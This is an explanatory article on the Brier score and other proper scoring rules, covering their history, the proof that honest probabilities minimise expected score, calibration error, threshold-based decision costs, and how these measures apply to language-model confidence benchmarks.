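# The Brier score and proper scoring rules for stated confidence, and how they relate to accuracy

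## Accuracy, stated probabilities and the Brier score

A forecast can be a plain call, such as "it will rain tomorrow", or a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain. Accuracy is the share of plain calls that turn out right, while the Brier score grades probabilities. Glenn Brier (1950) proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* for weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. It remains one of the best-known scoring rules, which are formulas for scoring a stated probability once the truth is known. AI researchers now use it on language models because these can attach a probability to a prediction or to one of their own answers. Accuracy and the Brier score can rank the same models differently.

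The outcome, o, is 1 if the event happened or the answer was right, and 0 if not. The stated probability, q, is the number between 0 and 1 that the forecaster or model reports. Accuracy, a, is the share of answers or yes/no calls that are right.

### Events in the world and answers to questions

Some stated probabilities concern an event in the world. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI models) that collects such events from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. One of its questions is whether the Boston Celtics will win the basketball championship, and the model gives a probability before the outcome is known.

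Accuracy needs a yes or a no, so for these forecasts an evaluator has to count any q above one half as a yes and ignore how far it is from one half. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds imagine a forecaster who states 51% for every event that goes on to happen and 49% for every event that does not. That forecaster has an accuracy of 100%. Yang and Mahns's team also objects on principle to scoring forecasts by accuracy, because a future event is partly chance, whereas whether a photograph contains a cat has a fixed answer. If each of many events has a 60% chance of happening, the best possible call is yes every time, and it will be wrong four times in ten.

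Other stated probabilities concern an answer that the model has just given, and q is the model's confidence that this answer is right. For example, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives models four-option questions and asks for a letter plus a number from 0 to 100, where 25 stands for a blind guess. Accuracy in this setting depends only on the letter, not on q, so a model can be very good at answering and very bad at stating its confidence. For events in the world, accuracy and the Brier score are both calculated from the same stated probability.

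### Getting a confidence out of a model

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, showed each model a question with its own full response and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. Language models produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every candidate token, so they also asked each model whether the proposed answer was "A. True" or "B. False" and took the probability of the token A as q. They also measured agreement between repeated answers by asking the model the same question ten times and setting q to the fraction of answers that matched the first. Since the first answer always matches itself, this confidence moves in steps of ten percentage points and never drops below 10%.

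Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, point out that token probabilities require access to a model's internals and partly reflect grammar and phrasing. Repeated sampling works on any model but multiplies the computation needed. Asking the model to state its confidence also works on any model and takes almost no extra computation, but across the 10 datasets, 11 models and 17 prompts they tested, the reliability of the stated number depended heavily on how they asked for it.

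A model's measured confidence can depend heavily on the format used to ask for it, so any figure for it reflects one way of measuring it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in different formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, with +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If the formats measured the same thing, they would rank the questions in roughly the same order, and the rank correlations between them would be near 1. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. In 13,121 of 15,000 cases the models stated a confidence of 90 or more, but in 27% of those cases the same model passed when given the choice, although under those payoffs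 anyone more than two-thirds sure should answer. These models have at most 7 billion parameters, and bigger ones may well be more consistent.

### The Brier score and its scales

For yes/no outcomes the Brier score, B, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (qᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts. Zero is the best score and 1 the worst. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if the event fails to happen, 0.7² = 0.49. Squaring makes big misses expensive: a gap of 0.9 costs 0.81, nine times as much as a gap of 0.3.

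Brier wanted to stop forecasters from playing to the score. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts, and under many grading systems a forecaster did better by hedging than by writing down what he actually expected. Brier looked for a system that would push the forecaster in no undesirable direction, and he thought that squared error on probabilities was one. A forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them up would be "fooling nobody but himself". (The modern term is *strictly proper*: a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability that he or she believes.)

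Brier illustrates the score with ten real forecasts of rain or no rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecasts score 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale. Someone unable to tell the occasions apart could have stated 30% every time and scored 0.21. Stating 20% every time, as a forecaster might if that were the usual rate for the season, would have scored 0.22. Noticing that the period was wetter than normal therefore improves the score slightly, and knowing which occasions would be wet improves it much more. The Weather Bureau had already tried the score on six-hour rain forecasts. Brier attributed some of the complaints about it to disillusionment, because using it had shown how rarely anyone could predict rain with much confidence.

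The scores in Brier's own article are twice as large, at 0.19 for the ten forecasts and 0.42 for the constant 30%. His formula covers events with any number of classes. For each forecast, it adds up the squared differences between the probability stated for each class and that class's outcome (1 for the class that occurred, 0 for the rest). The score is the average of these sums over all the forecasts, and it runs from 0 to 2. With only two classes, rain and no rain, the two squared errors are equal, so the score is exactly double the yes/no score.

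Both scales are in use, and scores are often published without naming the scale. The crowd-forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the 0-to-2 scale even for yes/no questions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, so a 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.18 there. By default, *brier_score_loss* in the widely used Python library scikit-learn halves the score when there are two classes and leaves it on the 0-to-2 range when there are more. A third convention divides the sum by the number of classes, and Lane's *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes it as modern usage.

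A few reference values help in reading any reported score.

| Forecast | One probability per question (0 to 1) | Summed over all classes (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on a yes/no event that happens | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Always 50% on yes/no events | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Blind guess among four options, 25% on each | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| Complete certainty, and wrong | 1 | 2 |

A stated probability of 0.5 always scores 0.25, because 0.5 is equally far from 0 and from 1. A blind guess among four options, stated at 25% confidence, scores 0.1875 on average, because it is right a quarter of the time, for a squared error of 0.75² = 0.5625, and wrong three-quarters of the time, for 0.25² = 0.0625. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use this average as the baseline for their four-option questions. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, gives the score for an even spread over K outcomes on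 the summed scale as 1 − 1/K, which is 0.75 for four. Dividing by the number of classes turns 0.75 into 0.1875, so the two methods give the same score for a blind guess. They give different scores for complete certainty in a wrong option, which scores only 0.5 after the division but 1 when only the stated confidence is scored.

No Brier score counts as good in every population. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, notes that if 10% of patients have a condition, a model that gives every patient a 10% risk scores 0.09. That looks much better than 0.25, the score for always stating 50%, but the model only needs to know the overall rate. Hoessly advises comparing Brier scores only within the same population.

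### Seven right out of ten

Suppose three models answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. The first states 100% confidence every time. The second states 70% every time. The third states 90% on its seven right answers and 20% on its three wrong ones.

| Stated confidence | Squared error, right answer | Squared error, wrong answer | Total over ten | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
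| Always 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 2.10 | 0.21 |
| 90% when right, 20% when wrong | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.019 |

Accuracy is 70% in every row, so it gives no reason to prefer any of these models, but their Brier scores differ by a factor of almost sixteen. The model that is always certain scores worse than it would have by stating 50% for every answer, even though most of its answers are right. The constant 70% matches the second model's overall accuracy but doesn't help the user find the three wrong answers. With the model that states either 90% or 20%, the user can discard every answer with a confidence below 50% and keep the seven correct ones.

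### Calibration and expected calibration error

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the things given 70%, about 70% happen. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

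ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |a_b − q_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, a_b their accuracy and q_b their average confidence. Zero is perfect.

For the model that is always certain, all ten answers fall into one bin and the gap is 1 − 0.7, so its ECE is 0.30. The model with a constant 70% has an ECE of exactly 0. Lane uses the same case, ten predictions at 0.7 with seven correct, to illustrate perfect calibration. The model with the best Brier score has an ECE of 0.13 (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2), since its 90% answers are always right and its 20% answers are always wrong. ECE and the Brier score therefore rank different models first. ECE measures only how closely the stated numbers match the frequencies, and a model can match them by repeating its average accuracy for every question, which Yang, Tsai and Yamada call "barely informative". The Brier score includes calibration but also gives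 credit for separating right answers from wrong ones.

ECE and the Brier score also disagree on real data. Ghosh and colleagues compared several kinds of confidence on the same 842 test questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). After calibration, stated confidence clustered near the overall rate of right answers, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task it never rose above 50%. Giving every question a confidence of 28% would produce a Brier score of about 0.20.

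ECE also depends on the choice of bins, which the Brier score doesn't use. In the same experiment, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, on the models' internal activations to produce a confidence. Its ECE on the same forecasts was 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

Authors use "accuracy" and "calibration" inconsistently, which matters when comparing papers. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of combined AI forecasts, uses "accuracy" for what the Brier score measures and "calibration" only for ECE, and warns that a lower ECE does not necessarily mean a lower Brier score. Good Judgment Open also reports Brier scores as forecasting accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call a lower Brier score "better calibration", which Hoessly lists as a common misconception. For example, the model that scored 0.019 has by far the lowest Brier score of the three,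 but its confidence is still too low when it is right and too high when it is wrong.

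## Theory: why an honest probability gets the best expected score

Brier intended squared error to give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they expect, and a few lines of algebra prove that it does. The proof distinguishes the forecaster's belief, p, which is the probability they actually hold, from the probability they state, q, which may differ from p.

### The expected score of any report

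The forecaster doesn't know the outcome but can work out what score to expect. From the forecaster's point of view the event happens with probability p, and the score is then (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen, and the score is q². On average, then:

expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying out gives q² − 2pq + p, and adding and subtracting p² turns this into

expected score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

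The second term, p(1 − p), does not contain q, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. It is the expected penalty for being unsure, and it ranges from 0 when p is 0 or 1 to 0.25 when p is one half. The first term, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive for every other report, so only the honest report minimizes the expected score.

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening and reports 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 90% to look decisive or 50% to be safe raises the expected score to 0.25. If the event happens, reporting 90% scores 0.01, compared with 0.09 for reporting 70%. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.81 and 0.49. Reporting 90% therefore has a 70% chance of improving the score by 0.08 and a 30% chance of worsening it by 0.32, which makes it worse by 0.04 on average.

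Small departures from honesty barely change the expected score, though. Someone who believes 70% and reports 72% worsens their expected Brier score by 0.0004, which is tiny next to the effect of luck on any single forecast.

### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the forecaster believes, no other report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. A rule can be proper and still useless for finding out what a forecaster believes. For example, a rule that gives every report the same score is proper, but a forecaster loses nothing by lying. Accuracy is also proper but not strictly proper, as the next section explains.

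Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report whose journal version appeared in 2007, trace the idea of proper scoring rules back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of the modern concept to a 1956 article by John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp. In a letter about that article, McCarthy (1981) described a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, and who has to choose the payments so that he reports "his actual subjective probabilities". *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) describes research in the 1960s and 1970s as still treating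 a score as, in effect, a reward system for getting human experts to express their judgments as probabilities.

A scoring rule can be a reward, where higher is better, or a penalty, like the Brier score, where lower is better. Converting one form into the other doesn't change which report is best. Neither does multiplying the rule by a positive constant or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, so a proper rule stays proper after any of these changes.

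### Why absolute error fails

The simplest alternative to squaring the error is absolute error, the distance between q and the outcome. Like the Brier score, it ranges from 0 to 1, and it is easier to explain.

Absolute error is an improper score. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, the expected absolute error is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + q(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in q, so the lowest expected error is at one end, unless p is exactly one half, when all reports have the same expected score. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 70%, 0.34 from reporting 90% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. Anyone whose belief is above one half minimizes the expected error by reporting 100%, and anyone whose belief is below it does so by reporting 0%.

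The same flaw appears when a forecast covers many possible values. The linear score is the probability the forecaster gave to the value that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery grant that it has intuitive appeal, but they show that a forecaster whose belief is a bell curve gets a better expected score by spreading the probability evenly over a narrow range around the peak than by reporting the bell curve.

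Cubing the error fails in the opposite direction. It penalizes large misses so heavily that a forecaster who believes 90% gets the best expected score by reporting 75%. Among penalties that raise the error to a power, only the square gives an honest forecast the best expected score.

Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, give the general condition. If φ(t) is the penalty when the report is a distance t from the outcome, the rule is proper exactly when φ′(t)/t is symmetric about one half, meaning that it is the same at 0.3 as at 0.7, and so on. Squared error is proper because φ′(t)/t is 2 everywhere. Absolute error is not, because φ′(t)/t is 1/t, which is about 3.3 at 0.3 and 1.4 at 0.7.

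### The log score and the spherical score

Good proposed the log score in 1952. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened: ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. The best possible score is 0, for complete certainty in the right outcome, and there is no lower limit. With the sign reversed, it becomes a penalty, like the Brier score. A forecaster with belief p expects a log penalty of −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p.

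The spherical score comes from 1960s psychology. It also starts from the probability given to what happened, but divides it by √(q² + (1 − q)²). Higher is better, and the maximum is 1. The name makes sense if one draws the belief as an arrow with coordinates (p, 1 − p) and the report as an arrow with coordinates (q, 1 − q). The division scales every report arrow to the same length, so only its direction affects the score. The expected score is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it is highest when they point the same way.

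The table gives the expected score of four reports for a forecaster who believes 70%.

| Report | Absolute error | Brier score | Log penalty | Spherical score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.707 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.762 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.729 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.700 |

The Brier, log and spherical scores are all strictly proper, so an honest report gets the best expected score under each, but they rank dishonest reports differently. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%, reporting 50% and reporting 90% are equally bad under the Brier score, 90% is worse under the log score, and 50% is worse under the spherical score. Rankings also differ for forecasters who are honest but mistaken. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules will unavoidably rank imperfect forecasters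 differently, even with unlimited data. A proper rule guarantees only that a perfect forecaster, one who reports the true probabilities, scores best in the long run.

### Every proper rule comes from a convex function

There are infinitely many proper rules, and one theorem describes them all. McCarthy published a version in 1956, though his article had an error in the two-outcome case, which Gleason pointed out to him. In 1971 Savage developed the result for forecasts with a finite number of outcomes, and Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised McCarthy's version. Gneiting and Raftery then proved it for outcomes of any kind.

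For yes/no events it works as follows, with scores written as rewards. Take any convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, that is, a curve that never rises above the straight line between two of its points, and let G′ be its slope. Then the rule that pays

G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the event happens, and
G(q) − qG′(q) if it does not

is proper. Conversely, every proper rule has this form, provided that its scores are finite (with an exception for forecasters who give zero probability to something that then happens). The rule is strictly proper when the curve has no straight stretches.

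The reason is visible on a graph with the forecaster's belief, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and the expected reward on the vertical axis. Any one report, say 70%, fixes two payoffs, one if the event doesn't happen and one if it does. These are heights at the left and right edges of the graph. For a belief in between, the expected reward is a weighted average of the two payoffs, so it lies on the straight line that joins them. Each possible report is therefore one straight line, and a forecaster does best by choosing the line that is highest at their belief.

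The rule is proper if the highest line at each belief is always the one for the honest report. The highest points then trace out a curve, G, which gives an honest forecaster's expected reward at each belief. Each line is a tangent to G, because it touches the curve at its own report and never rises above it. G is convex because it is the upper edge of a set of straight lines. Conversely, any convex curve defines a proper rule, in which the two payoffs for reporting q are the heights where the tangent at q meets the edges of the graph. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, notes that in this sense there are as many proper rules as there are smooth convex functions.

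Written as a reward, the Brier score is −(q − o)². An honest forecaster expects −p(1 − p), so G(p) = p² − p. This curve is U-shaped, with a value of 0 at both ends and −0.25 in the middle, and its slope is 2p − 1. At p = 0.7, its value is −0.21 and its slope is 0.4. The tangent there reaches −0.21 + 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.09 at p = 1 and −0.21 − 0.4 × 0.7 = −0.49 at p = 0. These are the negated Brier scores of a 70% forecast when the event happens and when it doesn't. For any forecast q, the tangent at q reaches −(1 − q)² and −q² at the same two points.

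Stating a probability other than your belief lowers your expected score by the gap between the curve and the tangent at the probability you state. For example, suppose you believe 70% but state 90%. The tangent at 90% touches the curve at −0.09 and has a slope of 0.8, so at 70% its value is −0.25, which is 0.04 below the curve.

The graph also shows what goes wrong with absolute error. The lines for all reports under this rule cross at a belief of one half. At any other belief, the highest line is the one for a report of 0% or 100%.

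Log scoring comes from the curve p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is also bowl-shaped and equals 0 at both ends. Unlike the Brier curve, it gets steeper without limit towards the edges. A tangent drawn very close to the right edge is almost vertical and reaches the left edge extremely far down, which is why log scoring has an infinite penalty. The more sharply a curve bends, the faster it rises above its tangents, and the more expected score a small misreport loses. The Brier curve bends equally at every belief, while the log curve bends about 25 times as sharply at 99% as at 50%.

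### Bounded and unbounded penalties

The Brier score and the log score differ most for forecasters who are very confident and wrong.

| Probability given to something that did not happen | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier penalty for a wrong forecast is hardly larger at 99.9% confidence than at 99%, while the log penalty grows by 2.3 with each additional nine and has no upper limit.

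A forecaster answers ten yes/no questions, giving 90% to the right answer on nine of them and 99.9% to the wrong answer on the tenth. The average Brier score is 0.109, much better than the 0.25 for always stating 50%. The average log penalty is 0.786, worse than the 0.693 for always stating 50%. The forecaster would need eleven right answers at 90%, instead of nine, to bring the average log penalty below 0.693.

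Greenberg considers this a defect for several reasons. He was designing the scoring for Calibrate Your Judgment, an app in which people practise stating probabilities on thousands of questions, and beginners sometimes predict very badly. If one miss can permanently ruin a player's total, the player may stop trying. He also suspects that a few enormous losses would make players avoid stating high confidence even when it is justified. And when a few outliers dominate the average, it takes many more forecasts to find out who is better, whether the forecasters are people or machines. Banning reports of exactly 100% doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster can still report 99.9999%. A benchmark that asks a language model for a whole number from 0 to 100 also encourages it to answer 100, and a single wrong answer at 100 makes the average log penalty infinite.

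One argument for the log score is that, if the questions are independent, the sum of the logs is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to the whole set of outcomes. The forecaster with nine good answers and one terrible one gave those outcomes a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.001, or about 0.0004. Someone who stated 50% throughout gave them 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, which is two and a half times as high. On this view, the log score is right to rank the second forecaster higher, and the Brier score penalises the first too little. Minimising the log penalty is also equivalent to maximum likelihood, which Waghmare and Ziegel call the most popular way of fitting probability distributions to data.

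This case is stronger for very small probabilities. Suppose a kind of failure occurs 1% of the time and a forecaster states 0.1%. An insurer who relied on that number would charge a tenth of the right premium. The error raises the forecaster's expected Brier score by less than 1%, from 0.0099 to 0.00998, but it raises the expected log penalty by 25%, from 0.056 to 0.070.

A separate argument for the log score applies only to questions with more than two possible outcomes. Suppose a question has three options and two models both give 50% to the right one. The first model splits the remainder evenly, and the second puts all of it on one wrong option. Their log scores are the same, but on the summed scale the first gets a Brier score of 0.375 and the second 0.5. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, proves that the log score is the only proper rule that depends just on the probability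 given to what happened. An older proof required the rule to be a smooth function, and McCutcheon removes that condition. Whether a score should ignore the probabilities given to the other outcomes is open to dispute. Gneiting and Raftery mention atmospheric scientists who think that, for quantities such as temperature, a forecast that was nearly right deserves more credit than one that was far off.

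Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, another public forecasting site, uses the log score. The Brier score, which is bounded, seems better when there are few forecasts or when people are still learning. The log score seems better when the difference between 99% and 99.9% has real consequences and there are enough forecasts to measure it.

Greenberg also describes a compromise. He takes a proper rule, subtracts the score a random guess would have received for the same outcome, rescales the result so that the best possible forecast gets a fixed number of points, and caps the confidence a player can state. Applied to the log score on true/false questions, with a cap of 99% and a maximum of ten points, this gives 10 for a right answer at 99%, about −57 for a wrong answer at 99%, and 0 for any answer at 50%. The rule stays proper within the permitted range because the subtracted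 amount doesn't depend on the report. But a player who is 99.9% sure can report at most 99%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

In the derivation, p is the forecaster's own belief, which need not be accurate. Suppose a forecaster believes 90% about a kind of event that happens half the time. Given that belief, reporting 90% is still the best choice, with an expected Brier score of 0.09. The actual average will be (0.9 − 0.5)² + 0.25 = 0.41, whereas someone who had never thought about the subject and said 50% would have scored 0.25. Both are honest, and under a proper rule neither has a reason to report anything else until they learn something new.

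The derivation also assumes that the forecaster has a belief to report. This is a reasonable simplification for people. But the small language models described in the previous section gave confidences that barely correlated across question formats, and for a system like that it isn't clear which number should count as p.

Proper rules do give some reward for learning. Suppose that a forecaster who would otherwise say 70% every time can run a test that splits the cases into two equal halves, one at 90% and one at 50%. The expected score improves from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. Because G is convex, extra information never worsens an honest forecaster's expected score. But a gain of 0.04 may not justify a test that takes a lot of time or money.

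McCarthy had already raised this problem in 1956. Besides honest reports, the client wants the weatherman to run every experiment that the client would run in his place, given the experiments' costs and the value of a better forecast to the client. McCarthy found that the payments that achieve this amount to selling the weatherman the client's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather at the probabilities that held before any experiment.

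## Theory: how the Brier score and accuracy are linked

Accuracy and the Brier score both measure the quality of yes-or-no decisions that someone could base on a stated probability. Accuracy uses a single threshold of one half, while the Brier score averages over all the thresholds that people might use, depending on how they weigh false positives against false negatives. This difference explains many of the cases in which the two measures rank models differently.

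### Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper

Accuracy is a proper scoring rule, though people often call it improper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. Any report above 50% has a 70% chance of counting as right, and any report below 50% has a 30% chance. No report has a higher expected accuracy than the honest 70%, so accuracy is proper. It is not strictly proper, because reports of 51%, 70% and 99% all have the same expected accuracy.

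The graph from the previous section shows the same result. An honest forecaster's expected accuracy is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Plotted against p, this forms a V with its lowest point at one half. The V is convex, so accuracy is a proper scoring rule, but it is not strictly proper because the V's arms are straight.

*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) proves that the result also holds for more than two classes. A forecaster who names a class expects to be wrong with probability one minus that class's probability. Naming the most probable class is therefore best, and every report that gives this class the highest probability does equally well.

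Accuracy may have a bad reputation because it doesn't penalize exaggeration. Absolute error, unlike accuracy, is improper, so a forecaster who believes 70% improves their expected score by reporting 100%. Under accuracy, both reports have the same expected score, so any outside reason to sound certain, such as impressing a client, can lead the forecaster to exaggerate.

Accuracy also becomes improper if the evaluator moves the cutoff away from 50% but still counts all errors equally. Suppose any report above 30% counts as a yes. A forecaster who believes the probability is 40% and reports it has a 40% chance of being right, but could raise that chance to 60% by reporting 20%, which counts as a no.

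For a model's confidence in its own answer, which accuracy ignores, accuracy is proper only in the trivial way that a constant score is.

Two forecasts can have the same accuracy but very different Brier scores. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for merging two probabilities for the same yes/no question. If the two probabilities are 30% and 80%, plain averaging gives 55%. A formula that treats them as the chances of two independent ways for the event to happen gives 86%. Both results are above 50%, so both count as a yes and have the same accuracy. If the event doesn't happen, the 55% forecast has a Brier score of 0.30 and the 86% forecast has a score of 0.74.

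### The cost of acting at a threshold

Suppose a fruit grower can protect a crop from frost for $100, and an unprotected crop loses $1,000 if frost comes. A grower with perfect foresight would pay the $100 only on frosty nights. Compared with that, a false alarm wastes $100. A missed frost costs an extra $900, since protection would have cost $100 anyway.

Dividing by the $1,000 at stake gives a loss of 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.9 for a missed event. In general, the loss is c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a missed event, where c is the price of protection divided by the damage it prevents. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace this cost model to Ångström in 1922 and note that Brier used it in a 1955 article with Thompson on the economic value of weather forecasts.

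The number c is also the probability of frost above which the grower should protect the crop. If frost has probability p, protecting the crop has an expected loss of (1 − p)c, and not protecting it has an expected loss of p(1 − c). The first is smaller exactly when p is greater than c, which here means when the chance of frost exceeds 10%.

Choosing a threshold therefore implies a judgment about how bad a missed event is compared with a false alarm. A threshold of 10% implies that a missed event is nine times as bad. A threshold of 50% implies that the two are equally bad, and a threshold of 80% implies that a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed event.

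### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

Schervish proved in 1989 that proper scoring rules are weighted sums of these threshold losses, with a weight for each threshold c between 0 and 1. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, state the result for rules that give a perfect forecast a penalty of zero. Such a rule is strictly proper if and only if the weight is positive at almost every threshold.

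Write L(c) for the average loss at threshold c. Each event that happened although q was not above c adds 1 − c, each event that did not happen although q was above c adds c, and the rest add nothing. The Brier score is then

B = 2 × ∫₀¹ L(c) dc

For a single forecast q, doubling the users' total loss gives the squared error. If the event happens (o = 1), users with thresholds c from q to 1 fail to act. Their losses of 1 − c add up to (1 − q)²/2, and doubling this gives (1 − q)². If the event doesn't happen (o = 0), users with thresholds from 0 to q act needlessly. Their losses of c add up to q²/2, and doubling this gives q².

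Accuracy depends only on the threshold c = 1/2. Both kinds of error have a loss of one half there, so the error rate is 2L(1/2) and accuracy is 1 − 2L(1/2). The Brier score is the average of the same quantity, 2L(c), over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

For example, compare forecasts of 51% and 99% for an event that does not happen.

| Threshold c | Loss after a 51% forecast | Loss after a 99% forecast |
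|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.95 |
| Twice the average over all thresholds (Brier score) | 0.26 | 0.98 |

Accuracy uses only the 50% threshold, where the 51% and 99% forecasts are equally harmful. The 99% forecast is worse because it also misleads everyone whose threshold is between 51% and 99%.

The log penalty weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at 99%. If the event happens, the weight cancels the 1 − c in the loss, and integrating the remaining 1/c from q to 1 gives −ln q. For any proper rule, the weight at each threshold is how much the rule's convex curve bends there. The V for accuracy bends only at one half, so all of its weight is there.

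Papers treat the factor of 2 differently. Zhu and colleagues define the Brier score as half its usual value, which makes it a plain average of L(c). Flores and colleagues leave the 2 out of their main theorem, although it follows from their proof.

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to measure the Brier score without seeing any probabilities. Some companies hide their language models' token probabilities but let users add a constant to a chosen token's score before the model answers. Adding the right constant to the score of the "yes" token makes the model answer yes exactly when its hidden probability of "yes" is at least a given threshold t.

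The evaluator draws a random t for each question and asks once. A missed event is penalized 2(1 − t), a false alarm 2t, and a correct answer zero. The average of these penalties is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. The random draws add noise with a variance of at most 1/(3N) for N questions, so with 1,000 questions the added standard deviation is at most about 0.018. The log penalty has no such bound, and confident errors can make the estimate very noisy.

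### Users who know their costs

The grower with a 10% threshold needs only L(0.1). This grower benefits from a model that separates nights with a 5% chance of frost from nights with a 15% chance, but gains nothing from separating 60% from 95%. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that such a user doesn't need a model that is well calibrated everywhere. The true frequency only has to be above 10% when the forecast is above 10%, and below 10% when the forecast is below 10%.

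Accuracy rarely suits such users, because it treats both errors as equally bad. In prostate cancer screening, it counts a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary treatment. The Brier score includes the right threshold but averages over many others. Half of its weight goes to thresholds between 25% and 75%, which suit people who consider neither error more than three times as bad as the other.

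Clinical statisticians' main objection to the Brier score is that it averages over thresholds no clinician would consider. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued in 2017 that it therefore does not measure how useful a test is to patients. They preferred net benefit, which is the share of patients a test correctly sends for treatment minus c/(1 − c) times the share it wrongly sends. Zhu and colleagues show that, at any one threshold, net benefit ranks two models in the same order as the threshold loss L(c), so the dispute is about which thresholds should count.

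To answer the objection, *A Consequentialist Critique* repeated the 2017 simulation with a million artificial patients, a fifth of whom had the disease. It also calculated a Brier score limited to thresholds between 5% and 20%.

| Policy | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) | Net benefit at 20% (higher is better) | Brier score limited to 5–20% (lower is better) |
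|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test (few missed cases) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Highly specific test (few false alarms) | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Treat nobody | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

A clinician who treats at a 5% risk regards a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The plain Brier score is seriously misleading for this clinician because it ranks treating nobody above the sensitive test. The limited score ranks the sensitive test first, as does net benefit at 5%. The two measures differ on treating everyone because that policy is worthless at a threshold of 20%, which the limited score reflects. The simulation confirms the objection to the plain Brier score in this setting, but it also shows that choosing the thresholds solves the problem while still scoring probabilities.

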